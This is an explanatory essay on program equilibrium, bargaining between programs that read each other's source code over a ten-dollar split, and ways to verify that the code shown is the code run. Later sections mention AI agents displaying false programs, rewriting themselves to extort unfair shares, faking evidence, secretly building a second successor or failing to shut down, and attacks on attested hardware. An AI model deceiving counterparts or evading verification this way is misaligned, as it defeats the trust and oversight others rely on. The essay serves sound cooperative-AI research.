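# Splitting ten dollars between two programs that can read each other's code

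## The game and what the programs are allowed to do

A bargaining problem arises when two parties can share a gain only if they agree on how to divide it. Management and labour face one over a firm's profits, as do a buyer and a seller when more than one price would suit them both. Game theorists usually model this with a sum of money, two players, and a rule for what happens if the players fail to agree. Here the sum is ten dollars and the players are two computer programs, each written by an author who wants as much of the money as possible. Each program can read the other's complete code before it moves, which can help the two reach a fair split but can also help one of them get nearly everything.

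Such settings can arise in practice. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had in mind software agents like the proxies that bid for users in eBay auctions. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add as examples smart contracts, AI agents whose source code other agents can see, and institutions that publish their rules.

### The demand game

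In the demand game, both players name an amount at the same time. If the two amounts add up to ten dollars or less, each player gets what it named. If they add up to more, both get nothing. Money that neither player claims is lost. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (2015) uses the same rule for a surplus of any size.

The game comes from the mathematician John Nash. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways to solve a bargaining problem. The first is to list the properties a solution should have and deduce the only outcome that has them all. The second is to model the negotiation itself as a game in which each player acts separately. The demand game takes the second approach, and Nash published it in the journal *Econometrica* in a paper with the same title (Nash, 1953).

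The usual tool for analysing such a game is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player could get more by changing only its own choice. Six pairs of demands illustrate this definition.

| Demands | Payoffs | Could either player gain by changing its own demand? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | No. Asking for more causes a clash and pays 0; asking for less pays less. |
| 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 | No, for the same reason. |
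| 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | No. The player with 0 gets 0 whatever it asks for. |
| 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | Yes. Either could ask for 6 and get it. |
| 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 | Yes. Either could come down to 4 and get it. |
| 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | No. Against a demand for 10, every demand pays 0. |

Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly ten dollars is an equilibrium, including ten and zero. That makes eleven equilibria in whole dollars, or 1,001 in whole cents. There is one more, in which both players demand ten and get nothing. If the players do not randomise, there are no other equilibria. When the demands total less than ten, either player could gain by demanding more. When they total more than ten, at least one player could gain by demanding less, unless both have demanded ten.

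Randomising adds further equilibria, and these waste money. Suppose each player demands three dollars with probability 3/7 and seven dollars with probability 4/7. A demand for three always fits, so it pays 3. A demand for seven fits only when the other player demands three, so it pays 7 × 3/7 = 3 on average. A demand between three and seven also fits only when the other player demands three, so it pays less on average. A demand above seven never fits, and a demand below three pays less than three. Neither player can do better by changing their demand, so this is an equilibrium. Both players demand seven, and so clash, in 16 plays out of 49, about a third of the time. Together they collect an average of six of the ten dollars.

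So the concept rules out very little here. It identifies pairs of demands that are stable once the players have reached them, but it gives the players no way to settle on the same pair. If one player demands seven dollars, expecting the other to take three, and the other demands five, expecting an even split, their demands total twelve dollars and both get nothing.

### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

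In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests a split, and the other, the responder, then accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose offers must be in whole cents. A responder who cares only about money will accept one cent rather than get nothing, and a proposer who foresees this will offer at most one cent. This reasoning, from the last move back to the first, is called backward induction.

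Nash equilibrium on its own allows many more outcomes. If the responder's rule is to refuse anything under five dollars, the proposer does best to offer five, and the responder loses nothing by having the rule because no low offer ever arrives. The standard objection is that the threat is empty, since a responder who was offered one dollar and was free to reconsider would take it rather than get nothing. In experiments with people, however, proposers offer around four dollars in ten, and responders often refuse less than three. Programs raise a different difficulty for the objection. A program's text settles in advance how it will respond to every possible offer, so it can't reconsider later, and a proposer that can read the text has good reason to take the refusal seriously.

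In the dictator game, one player divides the ten dollars and the responder has to accept the split. A divider who wants only money keeps all ten. The players don't bargain, but the demand game becomes very similar to this one when one program will accept whatever the other leaves.

### Disagreement payoff, security level and efficient split

The disagreement payoff is what each player gets if they don't agree on a split. In the ten-dollar game it is zero. This payoff limits which splits can be stable. If disagreement paid each player two dollars instead, a nine-to-one split would not be an equilibrium, because the player getting one dollar could force a disagreement and get two. Only splits that give each player at least two dollars could be stable.

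A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the demand game this is zero, the same as the payoff from a clash, because even a player that asks for one cent gets nothing if the other asks for ten dollars. The two values would differ if each player could choose to walk away with a sure dollar before the demands count. Each player's security level would then be one dollar, while a clash would still pay zero.

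Theorists measure security in two ways. In *Freaky Fairness*, the forum writer cousin_it defines a player's security value as the most it can guarantee itself if it chooses first. Tennenholtz uses a "threat point", the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold someone who then makes their best reply. In two-player games, the two values can differ if players can't randomise, but they are equal if players can. Both are zero in the ten-dollar game, because a player who demands ten leaves the other with nothing, whoever chooses first.

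A split is efficient if no change could give one side more without giving the other less. Six to four is efficient, but four to four is not, because two dollars go to nobody. Ten to zero is also efficient, since efficiency doesn't require a split to be fair. An author who asks only for an efficient result therefore leaves open how the ten dollars are divided.

### Programs in place of players

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program game as a higher-level game between designers, who each choose a program to play the original game for them. The programs read each other's source code before they play.

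For the ten-dollar case the definition runs as follows. Fix a set of programs. Each program in the set takes the text of another program as its input and returns a demand between zero and ten dollars. Write p(q) for the demand that program p returns after reading the text of program q. If one author hands in p and the other hands in q, the two demands are p(q) and q(p), and the rule of the demand game turns them into money:

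- the author of p gets p(q) if p(q) + q(p) ≤ 10, and 0 otherwise;
- the author of q gets q(p) if p(q) + q(p) ≤ 10, and 0 otherwise.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, reads payoffs off the two outputs in the same way. Three very short programs are enough to see the definition at work. In rough Python, with a function `run` that executes a program's text on a given input:

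```
def greedy(other):       return 9
def equal_split(other):  return 5
def yielding(other):     return 10 - run(other, my_source)
```

The greedy program and the equal-split program ignore the other program's code. The yielding program runs the other program to find out its demand, then asks for the remainder. Two equal-split programs get five dollars each. When the greedy program plays the yielding program, the greedy one gets nine dollars and the yielding one gets one. When the greedy program plays the equal-split program, neither gets anything, because their demands add up to fourteen dollars. Two greedy programs also get nothing.

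A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither author could gain by handing in a different one. If U₁ and U₂ are the two authors' payoffs, the pair (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium when U₁(p, q\*) ≤ U₁(p\*, q\*) for every program p in the set, and U₂(p\*, q) ≤ U₂(p\*, q\*) for every program q. Tennenholtz points out that this is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. When an author considers a different program, the other side's program stays fixed but its demand may change, because it now reads a different text, whereas in the ordinary demand game the other side's demand stays fixed.

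The greedy and yielding programs are not in equilibrium, though the pair looks stable. The greedy program's author could gain a dollar by submitting a program that demands ten, because the yielding program would respond by asking for zero. That new pair is an equilibrium, since one author already has everything and the other would get nothing with any program against a fixed demand for ten. Two equal-split programs are also in equilibrium, as are a program that always demands nine and one that always demands one.

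These fixed-demand pairs are examples of a general result. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that every Nash equilibrium in which the players do not randomise is also an equilibrium of the program game. They replace each player's choice with a program that makes that choice whatever it reads. Whatever a rival program computes, it must return some demand, and no demand does better against the fixed program than the equilibrium one. All 1,001 exact splits in whole cents are therefore equilibria of the program game, as is the pair in which both sides demand ten dollars.

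Much of the theory was developed for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the ordinary game, but it can become one when the players are programs that read each other's code. A theorem about programs that compare texts establishes which payoffs program equilibria can reach in general. In the demand game, every efficient split is already an equilibrium even if neither program can read the other. The difficulty is that there are too many stable splits, and the two programs' authors have opposite interests in which one comes about.

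### What the rules assume

The definition requires every program to finish and return a demand, but some programs can run forever. When the yielding program plays a copy of itself, each copy runs the other to compute the other's demand. That run has to run the first copy again, and so on without end, so neither copy returns a demand.

Theorists deal with the possibility that a program never halts in several ways. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs in which every program halts on every other. Tennenholtz uses a simple language without loops, so every program halts. Oesterheld also allows a default move for a program that never finishes. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined in that case and restrict the programs so that none can gain by failing to halt.

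Anyone who runs a real contest has to pick a default demand for programs that stall. If a stalled program counts as demanding zero, only its author loses money. If it counts as demanding ten, an opponent that asked for a modest share loses that share because the other program stalled. Tennenholtz gives whoever submits a faulty program a heavy loss and everyone else a large gain.

The authors submit their programs at the same time. Although the programs can read each other, neither author can read the rival program and then revise their own. If one author could publish a greedy program first, the other would do best to write a program that asks for one dollar, and the game would be more like an ultimatum than a simultaneous game.

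A further assumption is that each program reads the code the other actually runs. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call "the perfectly reliable exchange of source code" the most artificial feature of the setup. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each program only a belief about which program it faces, as when an agent can query a deployed AI model but cannot see its internal workings.

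Versions of the game differ on whether programs can access their own source code and whether they may randomise. The yielding program needs its own source code to run its opponent properly. Oesterheld generally assumes that programs have this access, and notes that an author can do without it by writing a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code. Tennenholtz lets programs randomise and uses average payoffs. In the related model of Kalai and co-authors, as Critch and colleagues describe it, the programs are deterministic and their authors randomise over which one to submit.

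### Where the idea came from

Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), independently proposed a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, McAfee wrote it as a formula of recursion theory and Howard wrote it in BASIC. Ariel Rubinstein returned to the idea in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. The Prisoner's Dilemma was the standard example in this work. Forum writers took up the splitting problem in 2009, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, posted a puzzle from Robin Hanson in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and any majority can be broken up by a better offer to some of its members. One commenter suggested reducing the ten agents to two,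 with neither getting any pie until both agreed, and another replied that this was the Nash bargaining game. In *Freaky Fairness*, cousin_it then had the players submit programs that receive one another's source code, and proposed a way for them to divide the proceeds. A correction in January 2011 greatly narrowed the result. The forum wiki's entry *Ultimatum Game* records a later exchange, in which Stuart Armstrong proved a limit on what efficient bargaining rules can achieve and Yudkowsky responded with a rule that gives up some efficiency.

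## How one program ends up with almost everything

The table below shows the two authors' payoffs if they can choose only the greedy, equal-split and yielding programs. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the left program's author, and the second is to the top program's author.

| | Greedy | Equal-split | Yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |
| **Equal-split** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
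| **Yielding** | 1, 9 | 5, 5 | neither halts |

When two yielding programs play each other, each keeps running the other and neither finishes, so their payoffs depend on the contest's rule for programs that never finish. Suppose the rule pays both authors nothing.

### The program that adapts

The yielding program is the best choice against any opponent with a fixed demand. No program can get more than 10 − d dollars from an opponent that always demands d, and the yielding program gets exactly that. It is the only one of the three that gets anything from the greedy program, and it gets the full five dollars from the equal-split program.

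The yielding program adapts to the code it reads, so an author who knows what it will do can exploit it. Against it, the equal-split program earns five dollars, the greedy program earns nine, and a program that always demanded ten would earn ten. Every extra dollar the opponent demands comes out of the yielding program's share.

This also means that some even splits are not equilibria. When an equal-split program meets a yielding one, each author gets five dollars, but the equal-split program's author could have gotten nine by submitting the greedy program instead. Two equal-split programs, however, are in equilibrium.

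Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, use the same pairing of an adaptable player and a rigid one to prove that every two-player game of a certain kind has an equilibrium. In these games, each player submits a rule that gives an action for every action the other might take. The proof gives one player a rule that always makes the best reply, and the other player picks whichever action leads to the outcome it likes most. In the ten-dollar game, the best replier is the yielding program, and the other player demands all ten dollars. However, every reply to a demand for ten pays zero, so a best replier has no reason to ask for zero rather than cause a clash. If it might cause one, the other player does better to demand $9.99.

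The model also covers the case where both players yield. Each asks for whatever the other leaves, so any split that uses up the full amount is consistent with both rules, and the rules don't determine which one results. Bastianello and Ismail treat this as a disagreement and give both players the worst payoff in the game.

### What a fixed demand for five protects, and what it costs

The equal-split program demands five dollars whatever it reads, so its opponent can never collect more than five. Either its author gets five dollars or both sides get nothing. An author who knows that the other side has submitted an equal-split program and still asks for nine dollars gets nothing, when asking for five would have earned five.

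Despite this protection, the equal-split program gets nothing from any program that asks for more than five dollars. If the other program asks for $5.01, the equal-split program loses five dollars because the two requests exceed ten dollars by one cent. Against the greedy program, it loses the dollar that the yielding program would have collected. If the other program asks for only three dollars, the equal-split program still takes five and two dollars go to nobody, whereas the yielding program would have taken seven.

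Which program does best depends on the opponents an author expects. Suppose the opponent is greedy with probability g, equal-split with probability e and yielding with probability y. The average payoffs are then:

- greedy: 9y
- equal-split: 5e + 5y
- yielding: g + 5e

The greedy program earns more on average than the equal-split program when there are more than five yielding opponents for every four equal-split ones. If half the opponents are equal-split and half are yielding, the greedy program averages $4.50 and the equal-split program $5. If one third are equal-split and two thirds are yielding, the greedy program averages $6, the equal-split program $5, and the yielding program $1.67. The yielding program does better than the equal-split program only when greedy opponents outnumber yielding ones by more than five to one.

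### Winning by giving up a choice

Long before anyone studied program games, the economist Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to make concessions. The greedy program's advantage over the yielding one is an example of this.

In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Refusing to go higher is unconvincing, because the seller knows the buyer would pay up to $20,000 rather than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than it is worth to him. The seller can see this and has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

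The bet is a commitment, which is a choice about future behaviour that its maker can no longer change and that the other side can see. If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. If the seller can find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled, the bargaining starts again. A program meets both conditions well, as long as the code the other side reads is the code that runs.

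Schelling noticed that it can also help a negotiator to be known to be unable to receive messages, because news of the other side's commitment then can't deter them. The greedy program has this advantage because it ignores its input, while the yielding program reads what its opponent has committed to and adjusts.

Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. If two people there bargain face to face, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. If they bargain by letter, each offer becomes binding when its writer signs it, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before either letter is delivered, and if their terms are incompatible there is no sale.

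Authors who submit programs at the same time are in much the same position as Schelling's letter writers, except that a program's demand can depend on the other program's code. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"* describes such conditional commitments as an alternative both to rigid demands and to conceding to whoever commits first.

A forum discussion of Schelling's work applied his argument to AI systems. Suppose one AI can prove its source code to another, and the other can't credibly deny having received the proof. The first AI could then rewrite itself to insist on an unfair share and prove that it had done so. If it did this first, the other would have to choose between a small share and nothing. One reply was that this works only on an AI that accepts the small share, so the rewrite gains nothing if most AIs would refuse an unfair deal even at a cost to themselves.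 Another was that two AIs reasoning this way would tend to wreck each other's plans.

### The one-dollar offer

Whether the unfair demand succeeds therefore depends on how the other side makes decisions. The ultimatum game is an example. Suppose offers must be whole dollars from one to nine, and the proposer knows exactly how the responder decides.

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. A causal responder therefore accepts one dollar, because refusing can't change the offer. Backward induction leads to the same result.

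Evidential decision theory recommends the act that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. It can differ from causal decision theory when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. For instance, a habit of refusing low offers might be evidence that high offers are coming. But once the responder has seen the offer, refusing gives it no new evidence about the offer's size, so an evidential responder also accepts the dollar. A proposer facing either kind of responder offers one dollar and keeps nine.

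Other decision theories tell an agent to choose a policy that answers every possible offer, and to take into account how that policy affects anyone who can predict it. *Timeless Decision Theory* motivates this approach with a traveller who is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading faces offers to take the traveller to town for $100, to be paid on arrival. A selfish traveller who decides only after arriving will have no reason to pay. The driver can see this and leaves, but would take a traveller whose settled policy is to pay.

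A responder can use the same reasoning to get most of the ten dollars. A proposer that can predict the responder's policy will offer exactly the minimum the responder accepts, just as it would offer five dollars to a responder that refuses anything less. The responder therefore does best by setting its minimum at nine dollars. A causal or evidential proposer then offers nine and keeps one.

In the ultimatum game, a responder that takes the offer as given ends up with one dollar, and so does a proposer that takes the responder's policy as given. In both cases, the other program chose its behaviour expecting its opponent to adapt to it.

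If both sides choose policies, neither has an obvious advantage. The proposer would like to offer everyone one dollar, and the responder would like to refuse anything below nine. If both adopt these policies, neither gets anything. Either side could get a dollar by giving way, but if it is known to give way, the other side has a reason to insist on nine. For example, if a proposer offers nine dollars whenever it sees that a responder has rewritten itself to accept nothing less, responders gain by rewriting themselves.

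Yudkowsky had already identified the underlying gap in *Timeless Decision Theory*. The theory worked when an agent could treat the other's decision as a function of its own, as with the driver in the desert. It had no general answer when each agent's decision depended on how the other's decision depended on it, unless the two agents were in symmetrical positions. Under a later proposal, the responder refuses low offers only some of the time, but often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

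### The race to commit

If the more rigid side wins, both sides have a reason to become rigid early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences as both "bullies" and "cowards". They make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them divide a pie, the one that commits first can get much more than the other.

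Which agent moves "first" here depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on clock time, so a race can arise even between authors who submit their programs at the same moment. Suppose one author works out that the other will submit the greedy program, and therefore writes a program that asks for one dollar. That author has in effect moved second, even if they finished their program a week earlier. An author who commits without thinking about the opponent can't be influenced in this way.

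Agents risk committing before they understand what they are committing to. Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent may not foresee a disastrous clash in time to avoid it, because foreseeing it takes time and thought, and the race rewards agents for committing before they have done that thinking. Both agents would benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing sooner. Kokotajlo was not certain that this would be a serious problem in practice.

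A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that an artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could defend itself simply by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made a narrower claim instead: if both sides have raced to commit and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposal could still keep the small overlap from turning into a disaster. This defence is not enough in the ten-dollar game. It keeps an opponent's commitment from influencing a program author's demand, but two authors who both use it can still submit demands that add up to more than ten dollars.

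More careful agents would not necessarily avoid this. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that the problem isn't limited to commitments that overlook basic contingencies, because agents that are uncertain about each other may knowingly accept some risk of conflict for a chance at a better deal. The post also argues that there is no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to settle on bargaining procedures similar enough that they agree on what demand is fair.

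### The Scheduling Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which both sides choose sensibly, given their beliefs, and still get the worst possible result. Two people use AI assistants to arrange a meeting in one of three time slots, and the meeting happens only if both assistants name the same slot.

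| Slots named | Payoff to person 1 | Payoff to person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both name slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both name slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both name slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Person 1 thinks person 2 may well submit a program that names slot 1 if the other program's code is exactly "always slot 1", and otherwise names slot 2, which person 2 prefers. This would be reasonable, because the program gets person 2 the better slot against any program that gives way and avoids a clash with one that never will. If person 1 considers this likely enough, the best response is to submit "always slot 1", so that both programs name slot 1.

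The example doesn't specify how likely is likely enough, but we can calculate it in a simple case. Suppose person 1 assigns probability q to the program with the exception and 1 − q to a program that always names slot 2. Person 1 then gets 3q on average by submitting "always slot 1". Any other program gets person 1 at most 1, because both of person 2's possible programs will answer it with slot 2. So person 1 should submit "always slot 1" whenever q is above one third. Person 2 can reason the same way and submit "always slot 2". The assistants then name different slots, and nobody meets.

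DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium. Each person's program is the best choice given what they believe about the other program, but those beliefs can be wrong. This is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium, which doesn't hold in this example because either person would want to switch after seeing the other's program.

The same reasoning is more tempting with ten dollars. Suppose the opponent's program is either the greedy program or one that demands one dollar from the greedy program and nine from every other program. If the second has probability q, submitting the greedy program pays 9q on average, while any other program gets at most a dollar. The greedy program is the best choice whenever q is above one ninth. If both authors put q at one in five, each expects $1.80 from the greedy program, so both submit it and both get nothing.

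As a remedy, DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a program that can renegotiate when the two default choices clash, for example by moving the meeting to slot 3.

### What a program needs to know about its opponent

A program that checks only the demand it is about to face can't distinguish these opponents. The greedy program and the program with the exception both demand nine dollars from a yielding program, but they respond differently to a greedy one. The equal-split program and a second program, which demands five from programs that insist on five and nine from programs that give way, both demand five from an opponent that insists on five. To choose well, a program has to work out how its opponent would respond to every demand it might make. Otherwise it can't determine whether standing firm would bring the opponent down to a fair share or cause a clash.

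Even that may not be enough, because two opponents can respond identically for different reasons. The seller in Schelling's example faces a buyer who won't pay more than $16,000. The buyer may have made the bet, or the house may be worth only $16,000 to them, and their incentives at the moment of sale are the same in both cases. But if the seller is known to refuse buyers who commit themselves in advance, buyers have no reason to make the bet. Refusing a buyer who values the house at no more than $16,000 only loses a sale.

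The same is true of a program that always demands nine dollars. If its author chose that demand because they expected opponents to yield, a known policy of refusing would have removed the reason for choosing it. If the demand has nothing to do with how opponents behave, refusing it costs a dollar and changes nothing. People seem to draw a similar distinction. In experiments, responders accept two dollars out of ten far more often when they know the proposer could not have offered more.

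Source code can show how a program responds, but it may not show why its author chose that response. An author who wants to exploit others also has good reason to disguise a greedy demand as one that was never aimed at anyone.

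## Making sure the code shown is the code that runs

Reading an opponent's code helps only if that code decides the opponent's demand. Suppose Alice and Bob each write a program, and Bob sends Alice the text of the greedy program. Bob may actually be running a different program. He may also replace the program after Alice reads it but before the demands count. Or he may run it exactly as printed but keep the power to switch it off or withhold the money, so that the decision is still his.

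Which kind of false program a player benefits from displaying depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by displaying a cooperative program and then defecting. In the demand game, a player gains nothing by displaying a modest program and then demanding more. If Bob displays the equal-split program but secretly demands nine dollars, Alice asks for five and both get nothing. Displaying a falsely greedy program can help, though. If Alice believes that Bob's program will demand nine, she asks for one and he collects nine. If she doesn't believe it and asks for five, Bob can ask for five too, provided he learns of her demand in time, so he avoids the risk of a real commitment to nine.

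The standard protocols that connect AI agents don't ensure that the code an agent shows is the code it runs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) examines Agent2Agent, a Google protocol through which agents delegate tasks and negotiate. Security work on the protocol deals with proving who an agent is, and nothing in the protocol governs what the agents agree on. Albayaydh and Zhao add a layer that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. In trials with two language models, structured negotiations always reached agreement, while unstructured ones did so in about 97% and 93% of cases, a difference of one or two trials in thirty. With ten dollars at stake, such a layer could block a split that adds up to eleven, but it couldn't tell whether an agent that threatens to refuse four dollars really would.

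### A neutral machine

The simplest remedy is a third party that collects both programs, stops accepting changes, runs each program on the other's text and pays out the ten dollars according to the two demands. Bob's share then depends on the program he submitted, even if he published a different one elsewhere. For short programs, this takes very little computation.

Alice has to trust the operator who runs the programs. If the operator shows Bob her program before he submits his, he can write the best reply to it, and if her program yields to whatever his demands, he can take all ten dollars. The operator could also misreport the result. Publishing both programs after the run, along with any random numbers they drew, lets anyone rerun them and catch a false result, but it doesn't expose an early leak.

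A mediator who vouches for the hidden parameters of AI agents can be bribed to misreport them. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that the mediator can do this at no risk, because no single agent has the evidence to prove it. They cite the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions as a warning about relying on one powerful operator, even one with a reputation to protect.

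### A program that both sides build

If no outsider is acceptable, the two sides can build the machine themselves. In a mailing list post, *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) likened AIs that want to cooperate to corporations that want to do the same. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but makes it harder to ensure that those who run the company serve its owners. Dai suggested that AIs might find merging much more attractive than corporations do.

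In 2009 a discussion on the forum LessWrong turned this idea into a procedure, starting from Tim Freeman's proposal for how an AI could prove what its source code is. The AI agrees to a replacement, and both sides watch the replacement being built to make sure it runs the promised code. The old AI then gives the replacement everything it controls and shuts down. In a merger, both AIs do this with a single replacement, whose code they agreed on beforehand.

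One side might hand over its resources while the other keeps its own. The suggested solution was to write the joint program to handle that case. If only Alice has handed over her right to make a demand, the joint program makes the same demand her own program would have made, so she loses nothing by going first. It carries out the agreed split only after both sides have handed over that right.

Participants also reduced the procedure to a simple game in which each side names a complete outcome and a fallback move. If both name the same outcome, they get it. If not, they play their fallback moves. Suppose Alice names an even split, Bob names seven dollars for himself and three for her, and both have demanding ten dollars as their fallback. They get nothing, just as in the demand game.

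If the players can randomise jointly, merging can make the same outcomes stable as exchanging source code can, namely all those that give each player at least its security level on average. With ten dollars, that includes every possible split. One critic objected that merging assumes the players have already done the hard part, which is to solve the bargaining problem by reaching an agreement. The post's author accepted that merging doesn't reduce bargaining, and said the aim was to eliminate courts. Merging also assumes that both sides can monitor the construction of a machine closely enough to detect tampering, which is expensive if it is possible at all.

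### Contracts on a shared ledger

A shared ledger, or blockchain, is a record that many computers keep, so no single owner can rewrite it. On ledgers such as Ethereum, anyone can pay to add a smart contract, a program that can hold money and release it according to fixed rules. A contract could hold the ten dollars, run both authors' programs and pay out the result. Anyone can check the code and what it did, and neither author can stop the payment unless the contract allows it.

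But contracts reach the ledger one after another, and the order matters. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) models games whose players can deploy contracts to act for them. A game with one contract is equivalent to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy before the others play. If only Alice can deploy a contract, she can commit to taking nine dollars and leave Bob with one. Sun and colleagues describe a similar outcome among learning agents, where one agent proposed contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. They expect agents to compete for the leader's position, for instance by flooding the network to block rival commitments.

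The operators who decide the order of waiting contracts can read a contract before it takes effect, simulate the outcome and insert another contract just ahead of it. If Bob's waiting program is the yielding one, an operator working with Alice can insert a contract that demands all ten dollars.

Authors can prevent this by committing in two steps. Each author first posts a hash of their program to the ledger. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and finding a second text with the same hash is infeasible. Once both hashes are posted, the authors publish their programs, and the contract checks them against the hashes. Short programs are easy to guess, so each author should add a long string of random characters to the program before hashing it. An author who dislikes the other's program may refuse to publish their own, so the contract also needs a penalty, such as treating a missing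 program as a demand for zero.

Large programs are expensive to run on a ledger. An author can run one elsewhere and attach a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, but Sun and colleagues report that in 2023 this took ten to twenty times the normal running time for a neural network the size of GPT-2, an early language model. Accepting results on trust and penalising anyone caught cheating takes less computation. This approach fails when someone can gain more by cheating once than the penalty takes away, and Sun and colleagues cite a case in which such an imbalance led to a loss of $20 million.

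### Hardware that attests what it runs

Some processors can produce evidence of what they are running. The chip keeps a program in encrypted memory that the machine's operator can't read, computes a hash of the program, and signs a report containing the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Alice checks the signature and checks that the hash matches that of the program Bob published.

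*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one such system, lists what she then has to trust: that AMD built no backdoor into the chip and has kept its root keys safe, that the firmware of the chip's security processor has no exploitable flaws, and that AMD's key service hands out genuine certificates. The system protects the environment a program runs in, not the program itself. If Bob's program accepts instructions from him over the network, he can still control its decision even though the report is genuine. Alice therefore has to read the program to check for any input he could use to steer it.

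She should also ask where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which the attacker fits a device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, which lets the attacker extract secrets. Fixing this requires changes to the processor's hardware. Guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, so a report from a cloud provider's machine deserves more weight than one from a computer in Bob's office. But physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind such reports from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP server chips.

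Physical security can replace some of this trust, though it would cost far more than the ten dollars being split. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme that doesn't need chips that both sides trust, but does need guards, controlled access and inspections of the devices' wiring. *AI Verification*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes anti-tamper techniques to stop anyone altering the software afterwards.

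### Whether a capable agent could fake everything

Forum writers have often objected that a sufficiently capable agent could fake any evidence the other side asked for. In the forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code*, one participant asked how an agent could ever rule out deception, given how much a successful deceiver gains.

One reply proposed that Bob's computer keep detailed logs, which Alice could audit at any time to check that they match both the published code and his visible behaviour. But logs showing that this code ran would not rule out a second program running beside it. To prevent that, Alice could make Bob's computer solve puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, leaving it no capacity for a secret program. She would need to know how much computing power he has, and a critic pointed out that he could hide a faster algorithm or deliberately slow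 his machine down.

Another forum proposal relies on timing. Suppose a piece of code takes ten seconds on a genuine chip, and the fastest known simulation of that chip takes twenty. An answer after 10.5 seconds is good evidence that the chip itself ran the code, unless Bob has secretly built faster hardware.

Others suggested leaving the existing machines alone and building a joint successor in a neutral place, as in the merging proposal. The objector replied that this does not solve the problem, because either side could fail to shut down or could secretly build a second successor to work against the first.

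The objection is much weaker when a third party holds the ten dollars. Bob may have other, secret programs, but they earn him nothing if the payout depends only on the one he registered. Faking is a serious problem when no outsider can hold the prize, for example when two AIs already control the resources they are dividing and either could seize more after the agreement.

Some promises can be checked without inspecting any code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose breach is visible in play, such as a promise never to take a certain action. If Bob promises not to demand more than five dollars, anyone who sees his demand can tell whether he kept his word. If he didn't, a court can punish him or his reputation can suffer. The punishment has to cost him more than the four dollars he would gain by demanding nine from an opponent that yields.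 A promise to refuse low offers is harder to enforce, because nobody can observe a breach until a low offer arrives.

### When to commit and what to look at first

Verification takes time, so each side has to decide when to commit and how much to learn about the other beforehand. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) divides the process at a time T, the first moment when both sides know which single program the other has committed to. Before T, a side can commit to all or part of its program, open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare, for instance by thinking longer or developing better ways to prove what it will run. After T, the two sides report their demands and what they will do if those demands are incompatible.

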